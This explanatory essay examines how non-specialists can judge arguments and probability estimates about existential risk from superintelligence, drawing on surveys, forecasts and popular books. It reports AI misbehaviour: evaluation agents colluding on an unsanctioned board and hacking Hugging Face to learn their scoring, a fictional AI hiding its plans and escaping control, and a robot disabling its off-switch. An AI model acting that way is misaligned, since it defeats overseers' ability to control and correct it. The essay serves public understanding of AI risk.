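# How Non-Specialists Judge Arguments About Superintelligence and Their Probability

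## The argument about superintelligence and what it means to give it a probability

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying. Some of their leaders and researchers, along with academic computer scientists, have warned that the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential catastrophes from disasters that might affect a tenth of the world's population but leave the survivors able to recover.

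Most people who hear the warning about superintelligence are lay readers, with no professional training in AI. They encounter it in popular books, the news and posts by people who work in the industry, often with a percentage attached. To make sense of it, they need to understand the argument and what the percentage means.

### The argument in six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set the argument out premise by premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), with 2070 as the horizon; the popular books tell it in their own ways. Carlsmith's version does not need full superintelligence. As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the threshold, it is enough that machines outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research, engineering, military or political strategy, and persuasion. In plain words:

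| Step | Kind of question | What a sceptic denies |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can come to exceed human ability. | Technical | That engineers can build such machines within the next few decades. |
| Companies and governments have strong reasons to build them. | Economic and political | That competition must beat caution, when law and liability can make carelessness expensive. |
| Training does not reliably fix the goals a system ends up with. | Technical | That the errors will be large enough to matter on this scale. |
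| Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction. | Part technical, part philosophical | That an agent will pursue whatever is useful to it, at any cost to others. |
| A sufficiently capable system could prevail over people who tried to stop it. | Part technical, part a matter of security and politics | That some loss of influence to machines would grow into a total one. |
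| People would then lose control of their future for good, or die. | Part factual, part moral | That a future run by other minds would have to be a catastrophe. |

Grey and Segerie include a competitive trap among the reasons companies would build superintelligence. A company that cuts its safety testing gains on its rivals, who then cut theirs, and all of them end up less careful than they would like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because he believes the race would go on without him. Drug companies compete just as hard, but they seldom race to the bottom on safety, because regulators and courts punish failures. This step in the argument therefore depends on what governments do, and a reader can have a view on that without knowing computer science.

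Training is harder to judge from outside. Researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. Developers cannot write those goals out in full, so they reward behaviour that looks right, and they can end up rewarding behaviour they did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of the whole argument, collects examples. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

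Thorstad accepts that such things happen but doubts that they scale. Language models can interpret a good deal of what people mean and predict a good deal of what they would object to. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can identify the objection, but weaker evidence of how it would act, since answering a question in a chat is very different from working for hours on a task that is scored at the end.

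The step about resources assumes that some means help with almost any end, an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will probably do it better if it has more money and computers and nobody switches it off. Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily do everything that would help it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument also has to show that many kinds of agent would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments have not established this, which doesn't mean it is false. A defender can reply that training would have to instil scruples like Thorstad's without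 fail, so the dispute about power depends on the dispute about training.

Readers in 2026 could also use recent events as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* took April as its baseline, when the best models could complete software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, with an 80% success rate. The median expert in its survey gave a 50% chance that models would reach eight-hour tasks by 2030; the public's median was 2037. By December, models were often finishing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

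In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores. This bears directly on whether training produces the goals that developers intend, but much less on whether a system could overpower everyone who tried to stop it. The programmer Armin Ronacher, writing about the year's hacks in *P(doom)* (September 2026), thought that people could still switch such systems off once they found them, and that an agent copying itself elsewhere to survive was not close, though entirely possible. Axios' *Here's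 how AI could kill us all*, from the same month, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

### A number for something that has never happened

A post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set off that September's coverage. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

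Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who gives 10% expects the event about as much as they would expect to draw the one black ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but extinction by machine has never happened, so it has no frequency. Grey and Segerie point out that there is no standard method to use instead. Carlsmith, who assigns such probabilities to a chain of premises, admits that the premises themselves are imprecise.

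Subjective probabilities still have to follow rules. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance has to give survival 90%, and has to give at least 10% to any wider class of disasters that includes extinction. Over many forecasts, a person's probabilities can also be tested for calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

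Short-range forecasts about AI can be tested this way, and their record is uneven. In a 2021 contest that Grey and Segerie describe, forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. It scored 50.3%. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something "extremely bad" such as extinction. Their accuracy on the tests does not show that these estimates are accurate too. Forecasts of test results can be checked every few months, but extinction could happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast. Human survival to 2036 would also settle little, because a 10% forecast of extinction by then gives survival a 90% chance.

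Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, puts the probability at 10–20%, but he told CNN, as Axios reports, that anyone who offers such estimates is "really just making a wild guess." AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers gives two reasons to collect them anyway. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that. And a government deciding whether to regulate a technology relies on some guess about the future, even if nobody writes it down. Both reasons are sound as far as they go, and neither requires precise figures. AI Impacts asks readers to treat its survey figures as rough estimates.

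Surveys collect many such guesses and summarize them as a single number, which depends heavily on the type of average used. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median, the middle answer when the answers are ranked, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by five, is 16%. If the most worried person had answered 92% instead, the mean would be 22% and the median would still be 5%.

Real answers are lopsided in this way. In a 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Nearly half of the researchers (47%) answered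 10% or more. A newspaper could truthfully print "5%", "16%" or "nearly half see at least a one in ten chance", but someone who read only one of these would have a poor idea of the other two.

### What p(doom) refers to

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. It began as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss reasoning and AI risk. By October 2026 the economist Tim Harford was calling it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Two people who give a p(doom) may have different outcomes in mind, over different periods and on different assumptions, even though the notation looks like it stands for a single quantity.

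The most obvious problem is that people give probabilities for different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction, permanent disempowerment, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and catastrophes from which people recover, and warns against combining estimates of different outcomes. Lists of famous people's p(doom)s routinely do this. The entry for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is usually 10–25%, but he was describing the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which covers much more than extinction. A commenter on Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagines a conversation in which Alice says 90%, meaning that people will lose control, and Bob says 5%, meaning that people will die. They may agree about everything that is going to happen, yet each will think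 the other is badly wrong.

It is just as easy to misstate a time limit. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade", then a few lines later restates it as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, 10% in a decade would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, so the restatement would more than double the claimed probability. Over a century, the same yearly risk would give a 65% chance. The risk may vary from year to year, but a chance of 5% within a hundred years always means at least 5% for all time, as AI Impacts notes about its own survey.

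A person's p(doom) also depends on what it is conditional on. King distinguishes the probability that AI kills everyone within some period from the probability that it does so once somebody has built superintelligence. If someone gives a 50% chance that anyone builds it by 2050, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, then, leaving aside dangers from lesser systems, that person's p(doom) is 40% assuming superintelligence is built and 20% without that assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants the figure to depend on what people do about the danger. In a thread reproduced as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he suggests asking instead what is the least that policy would have to do to prevent extinction.

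The audience at a Harvard event answered the researchers' question with an "unimpeded" condition added. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. It is unclear how much of that gap the condition explains, because the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers.

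### The lay reader's problem

A lay reader deciding what to think about superintelligence has to judge the argument, judge the people who make it, and interpret the probability attached to it. Doing one of these well helps little with the others.

Judging the argument takes more than general cleverness. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, agreed in 2026 to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He did not agree because of expertise, according to *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), which says, "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it." Gowers can follow a proof better than almost anyone, but that skill can't settle whether training will instil the right goals, because the answer depends on how real systems behave and on what later ones will be like.

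So readers rely on experts, but must also judge them. Many of those who know the systems best work for the companies that build them. Experts also disagree widely about the probability of doom. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Researchers as a group also gave mixed answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues. In that survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, yet 55% of those who answered another question attributed people's concerns about AI's future risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

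The argument is separate from the probability someone gives it, and treating them as the same thing is a mistake. Shendruk fairly objects that "10%" sounds scientific and has no data behind it. But this doesn't refute any of the argument's six steps, and someone could believe all six without ever giving a percentage. The opposite mistake is to calculate with the figure as though somebody had measured it. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is correct, but nobody can observe whether a piece of research has changed the probability by that much.

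Asking a chatbot will not solve this problem for a reader. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers were much closer together than the human researchers' answers, and probably not independent of them, since 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk worries that the models may convey a consensus that people do not have.

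## How popular books explain the technical claims

The best-known popular books that give the whole argument are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All four explain technical claims through stories and comparisons, which are easier to remember than the reasoning behind the claims but don't always match it. The books also differ in how sure they sound. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which treats AI as one threat among several, is the only one of the five to give its author's own probability of catastrophe.

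### Who the books are for

Miles Brundage noted in an academic journal review that before *Superintelligence*, people curious about the long-term risks of AI had to rely mostly on conference papers, edited collections and journalistic books. Bostrom told the interviewer in *Letter from Utopia* that he wanted both to draw attention to the risk and to help people find specific research projects to pursue. A book that does both is hard to keep simple, and Bostrom says in the preface, quoted in Chace's *Book review*, that he tried to make it easy to read, "but I don't think I have quite succeeded". He wrote it for an earlier version of himself and admitted that this could be a narrow audience. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) describes the book as very readable for anyone with a passing familiarity with AI, probability theory and philosophical analysis. Few lay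 readers know all three, but they can skip most of the technical material, which Bostrom put in boxes.

Tegmark, a physicist, opens his book with a short thriller, also published in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, a secretive group inside a company, the Omega Team, builds a general AI called Prometheus. Impett's *Prometheus Wired* recounts how the AI earns money on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and then from computer-animated films. The AI also sets off a technology boom by feeding research to human scientists, and it manipulates elections until the company runs a world government. Later chapters range from what memory and computation are to jobs, weapons and the next 10,000 years.

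Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, wrote for a general audience but also hoped to change specialists' minds. The main text requires no technical background, and four appendices explain the core concepts. He had first presented the ideas in public in November 2013, at an art gallery in south London, to an audience of mostly retired non-scientists. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilization had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. The book includes this scenario, with humanity sending the aliens an out-of-office reply.

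Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had spent years making their case, mostly to people who already followed the subject. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, describes their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as a distilled version for the mass market. Penguin, the publisher, says on its page for the book that the technology may be complex "but the facts are simple". Every chapter opens with a parable, which *The end is nigh*, a review in *The Spectator*, compares to a "Just So Story".

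The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is fiction. A company trains an AI called Sable, which hides its plans, escapes the company's control and eventually brings about human extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one way things could go and don't claim to know the actual way. Doubting any episode doesn't refute the book, and finding every episode believable wouldn't show that an AI would want to do what Sable does.

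### Why a system's goals might differ from its makers' goals

All four books need to explain how a system could end up with goals that its makers did not want. This can happen in two main ways. In *misspecification*, developers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to do it, as the agent with the bucket over its head did. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is fine, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. The agent that pursued keys is an example.

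The LessWrong *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares uses letters to explain misspecification and misgeneralisation. Developers want Y but can't measure it, so they reward X, which approximates Y. Training then produces a set of drives, A to E, which together lead to X during training. Misspecification means that X is a poor stand-in for Y, and misgeneralisation means that A to E stop leading to X once conditions change.

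In "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows" (Bostrom 2014), a flock decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and the flock sets off. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, which turns out to be extremely hard with no owl to practise on. The fable illustrates well that companies are building ever more capable systems before anyone knows how to control a superintelligence, and that it is hard to test a method on something that doesn't exist yet. But owls naturally eat sparrows, whereas an AI's makers choose how to train it, and the fable doesn't explain why the AI's goals would be wrong.

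Lay readers may miss the point of the fable. One member of the *Superintelligence reading group* thought it a very clean introduction to AI risk, then had a number of acquaintances read it. Most didn't come close to the intended message, even though they could see the book's title. They were more likely to read it as a story about the futility of bending nature to human whims. This informal test suggests that the fable is clearest to people who already know the argument.

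Bostrom's paperclip maker is closer to the technical claim. An AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, then more and more of the universe, into paperclips. The harm comes entirely from a misspecified aim, so the example corrects the common idea that a dangerous machine has to be malicious. It also looks silly, because no company would give a powerful system that aim. Bostrom's reasoning doesn't depend on paperclips, but readers have to think of a realistic misspecified aim for themselves.

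Tegmark's Omega story hardly bears on the claim, because Prometheus does what its makers want and the danger is that a handful of people gain control of the world. Impett adds that Tegmark thinks Prometheus would inevitably escape its makers' control, a possibility that a later chapter takes up. To explain goals, Tegmark uses a smaller example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes this literally, the passenger arrives sick and with the police in pursuit. The example makes it easy to see how much an instruction leaves unsaid. But the passenger survives and the manufacturer can fix the car, so the example omits the inability to correct a mismatch, which is what would make it catastrophic.

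**Russell's Midas, coffee and gorillas.** Stuart Russell uses the myth of King Midas to argue against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his wish was granted. You On AI's *Stuart Russell* recounts that this included his food and his daughter. Russell traces the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, after seeing a program learn to play checkers better than its creator, Wiener wrote that "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose put into a machine is the one we really desire.

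The Midas story is an excellent illustration of misspecification, but it doesn't illustrate misgeneralisation, because the wish comes true exactly as spoken. It also makes the mistake look final, although engineers can normally test a system and change its objective. Russell addresses this with another example, a robot sent to fetch coffee. He argues in his lecture slides that the robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it must disable its off-switch. That follows if fetching coffee is the robot's only goal. A robot that also had the goal of obeying its owner would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

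Bostrom, and later Russell, used gorillas to illustrate the power that comes with greater intelligence. Gorillas' survival now depends more on people than on gorillas, although people never set out to harm them. The comparison shows why the less intelligent species is in a weak position. It is limited, though, because people design AI systems, whereas gorillas did not design people.

Russell's most useful example is a real one, the algorithms that social media companies use to choose posts that get as many clicks as possible. According to Russell, these algorithms learn to change users' preferences, because it is easier to predict what people with more extreme views will click on. Lay readers can compare this with their own experience. Russell also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, which is a very large historical claim to support in a few sentences.

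His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, and that therefore ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. This is a natural answer to the Midas problem, which comes from a fixed wish. It may not address misgeneralisation, because training could also fail to produce the intended uncertainty.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main concern is misgeneralisation. Engineers, as they put it, "grow" an AI instead of crafting it, by adjusting billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody understands. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they compare these numbers with DNA. Nobody can read a person's genome and predict how that person will behave, and engineers know even less about how a model's numbers relate to its behaviour.

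They use evolution to show what such a process can produce. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and "got creatures full of preferences as a side effect". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led people to eat healthily in the ancestral environment. Once people could make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat unhealthily. A mismatch that had been small during "training" became large when technology improved.

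This is a good illustration of misgeneralisation, and the only one in the four books that shows why a problem might stay hidden until a system becomes more capable. But the book draws a much stronger conclusion from the chapter, that a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The evolution of one species can show that such a mismatch is possible, but not how likely one is in a different process.

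### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Developers train modern AI by gradient descent. They run the system on a batch of examples, calculate how the score would change if each of the system's internal numbers were slightly different, adjust all the numbers in the direction that improves the score, and repeat. For years before the book came out, critics argued that gradient descent is too unlike natural selection for either to be evidence about the other. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists essays on this point.

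The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly outgrow the methods that had kept it under control, as human abilities leapt ahead of other animals'. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, through what Pope counts as billions of steps, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies. Natural selection only slightly changes which traits are common in the next generation. AI training keeps what the system has learned, so it has no such loss to overcome. If that is right, human history gives little reason to expect the same kind of leap from AI. But Pope's point is mainly about abilities, and an AI's goals could still go wrong without a leap.

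A more damaging objection is that nobody directed natural selection. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals. Breeders have a purpose and select animals based on the results, which is how people turned wolves into dogs. Developers likewise choose the tests and discard models that fail them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has imagined breeding people for friendliness, with the smartest of the friendly ones running the process carefully and continuously. He thought it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

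*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, the online supplement to the book that contains most of the reply, agrees that gradient descent is very different from natural selection but argues that the differences make matters worse. Natural selection has to fit everything it "learns" into a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, roughly 750 megabytes, and can add only a handful of bits per generation, so it strongly favours simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking friendly to one another. Genes could not encode a complete guide to faking friendship, and the simple solution was for people to really be friendly. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers at every step and can store a huge number of conversational patterns. It has much less need of the simple solution, so a model could learn to sound friendly without being friendly.

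*Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement, argues that human sympathy is a by-product of how early humans predicted other people. On this account, they used their own brains as a template, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI starts without a humanlike brain and has to learn about people from the outside. The supplement compares hoping that it will be kind to expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood because human arms are.

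This is a serious answer to anyone who expects AI to turn out nice because people mostly did. It is a weaker answer to the breeding objection, which relies on someone checking the results and doesn't require AI to resemble people. *Human Values Are Contingent* comes closest to answering that objection when it remarks that engineers might well solve the problem with many decades and unlimited retries, but won't get them. So the two sides disagree mainly about testing. Breeding works because the animals can't fool the breeder, who can always try again with the next litter. It is the better comparison if developers can detect bad goals in weaker systems and correct them before building stronger ones, but it isn't reassuring if a capable system can recognise a test and pass it while having different goals.

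The reply also weakens the analogy it defends. If the two processes differ so deeply, the human taste for sugar is weak evidence of how an AI's goals will turn out. The authors themselves recommend using specific, narrow biological analogies "with care". *Natural selection vs gradient descent* defends a use of evolution that seems about right, as an example of how a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal, or even know what it is. Other examples would work as well. *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that learned to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was moved, the AI went past it towards the top-right corner. This example shows the same problem in an actual machine, and readers don't need to know any biology to understand it.

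The same critic complains that the book offers parables in place of arguments and mostly ignores how evolution and training differ. A commenter replied that such arguments were in the online appendices, which was probably the wrong place for them. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction* that the book stands on its own and covers the entire core argument, and that the supplements are for readers with a specific question or objection. *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions that the chapter covers implicitly. A lay reader who has never heard of gradient descent is unlikely to object that the two differ, and so may never see the reply.

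Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it. The article argues that this merges understanding with acting, so that anything intelligent enough is by definition an agent that shapes the world. The same criticism could be made of Tegmark's definition, recorded in sive.rs' *Life 3.0* as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", and of Russell's, which is also about achieving objectives. The criticism is sound against anyone who argues that a very clever machine must have goals simply because it is clever. It matters less in practice, because companies are deliberately building systems that act.

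### How likely the authors think it is

**Bostrom** hedges almost everything. He explains in the preface that he placed each "might" and "probably" with care, and that he still expects to have made many mistakes. In a chapter whose title asks whether doom is the default outcome, he answers that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future of life that began on Earth, "could easily" have goals unlike human ones, and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. The wording shows which claims he is surer of, but the words have no fixed values. One reader could reasonably take them to mean 50%, 40% and 80%, each assuming the claims before it, which makes the probability of all three 16%. Another could just as reasonably take them to mean 80%, 70% and 90%, which makes it about 50%.

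Tegmark's book offers readers a choice of futures, starting with a "libertarian utopia". The interviewer for Ask A Biologist took its big question to be "What sort of future do you want?" Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* found Tegmark more optimistic than Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, but still concerned about the goals AI might develop. A long list of possible futures is good for discussion, but readers may assume they are all about equally likely, which the list doesn't imply.

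**Russell** argues that if people put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than they are, "it will achieve the objective, and we lose". He doesn't say how likely people are to do this. In 2019 he wrote that success in AI was not certain, and was quite unlikely within the next few years, but that it would be prudent to prepare for it. He also wrote that creating superintelligence would be the biggest event in human history and "perhaps the last".

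Russell uses a story from nuclear physics to show that confident denials are unreliable. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a fair reason not to rule things out, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is near, because experts have also been too optimistic. A few pages earlier, Russell describes the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who thought that a carefully selected group of scientists could make a significant advance on some of AI's main problems in one summer.

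Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of their conclusion, and they emphasize this. In *Book review*, Jeremy Williams (2026), a non-specialist, found their book's confidence frustrating. He quotes their boast that they have not "taken refuge" in words such as "maybe" and "possibly". Their claim still has conditions, which are easy to miss in the title. They say that if anyone builds superintelligence by methods at all close to today's, while people understand AI about as poorly as they do now, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

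They justify their certainty by arguing that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not. They consider it hard to predict when someone will build superintelligence, or what the headlines about AI will be in two years. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their examples of easy predictions. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket won't win without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will end up. In their view, what happens to people after someone builds superintelligence is also easy to predict, because almost any goals it might have would lead to a world without people, even though the goals themselves are unpredictable.

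It is easy to predict that a lottery ticket will lose because the odds are known. A ticket in a lottery that draws six numbers from 49 covers one of about 14 million combinations. Nobody has counted the possible goals of an AI or worked out what share of them would be safe for people. Developers also try hard to train an AI towards the goals they want, rather than picking a goal at random. The book says these efforts will fail, and that may be right, but the support for this claim has to come from the argument about training, not from the lottery comparison.

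The same authors have worded the claim differently in conversation. Soares told Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, everybody's death is "the most likely outcome". A *New York Times* reporter recalled that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. Astral Codex Ten describes the two as reluctant to give a number and puts their probability at about 95–99%. "Most likely" is much weaker than 99.5% and could mean little more than an even chance. The figure the reporter recalled is also not conditional on anyone building superintelligence, so it requires confidence that someone will.

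In a table in *The Precipice*, summarized by Wikiwand, Toby Ord gives unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and all causes together 1 in 6, so AI makes up more than half of the total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* collects his warnings that the figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude and are not completely objective or precise. He says any of them could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 1 in 10 covers anything from about 3% to 30%. He also accepts that the evidence and arguments about AI are far from conclusive. He thinks a reader who put the risk at 1 in 100 would not be so far from him, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move someone from one figure to the other, and either would make AI a global priority.

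Ord's 1 in 10 can be compatible with "everyone dies", even though it looks far milder. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what happens if someone builds superintelligence, while Ord also takes into account the chance that nobody does. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but gives only a 10% chance that anyone will build it this century. That reader's probability of extinction from superintelligence this century is 9.9%, almost exactly Ord's figure for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building it, so they are not predicting that everyone will die whatever people do.

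### What a lay reader can check

| Book | A lay reader can check | A lay reader has to trust the author on |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Whether a conclusion follows from the premises Bostrom gives for it. | Whether real AI systems resemble the agents he reasons about. |
| *Life 3.0* | Whether people already make money and win influence in the ways the Omega Team does. | Whether one machine could do all of it without outsiders noticing. |
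| *Human Compatible* | The history, such as Wiener's 1960 paper and the *Times* report on Rutherford. | Whether a machine designed to be uncertain about its goals would in fact accept correction. |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Whether the lottery and the ice cube are good comparisons for an AI's goals. | How training shapes goals, and whether aligned ones are "vanishingly unlikely". |
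| *The Precipice* | Whether the estimates fit together, and whether those for natural disasters fit the historical record. | Why the figure for AI is 1 in 10 and not 1 in 100. |

Some passages are easier to check now than when they were published. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, still seemed "shallow" compared with a human twelve-year-old, and that this would not last. By August 2025, they conceded in *Deep Differences* that it was already a lot harder to call the newest models shallow. Someone who uses the AI agents of late 2026 can see that Yudkowsky and Soares were right to expect rapid improvement. Russell's more cautious forecast has also held up, since seven years later nobody has built superintelligence. But both forecasts are about what machines can do, not what a superintelligence would want.

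## How readers judge whether an unprecedented scenario is plausible

Lay readers can see how capable today's machines are, but not what a superintelligence would want or whether people could stop it. So they judge a scenario about one by how coherent it is, how easily examples come to mind and what it reminds them of. These shortcuts, which psychologists call *heuristics*, work well enough in daily life, where likely events tend to be familiar and easy to imagine. But they don't follow the rules of probability, so the way an author tells the story can change how likely it seems without giving readers any new evidence.

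### Why details make a story convincing

People sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed claim that it entails, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller, so the added detail makes the description fit her better even though it rules out some possibilities.

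Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. They had another 119 students rate the probability of each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. Training helped only partly, as 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake.

Their forecasting experiments are closer to the case of superintelligence. In April 1982 they asked students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The average answer was 2.2%. Other students estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%, although an earthquake there is only one of many possible causes. The effect was larger at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where most of the participants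 were professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with the same suspension. (These averages are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers.)

Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Most readers also meet a scenario without the plain claim next to it for comparison. Students who had not thought of an earthquake as a cause could reasonably raise their estimate of a deadly flood after reading about one. But they should then think a flood from any cause at least as likely as a flood from an earthquake. Similarly, a reader who finds a story about AI convincing may have good reason to take catastrophe more seriously, but not to expect it to happen as the story describes.

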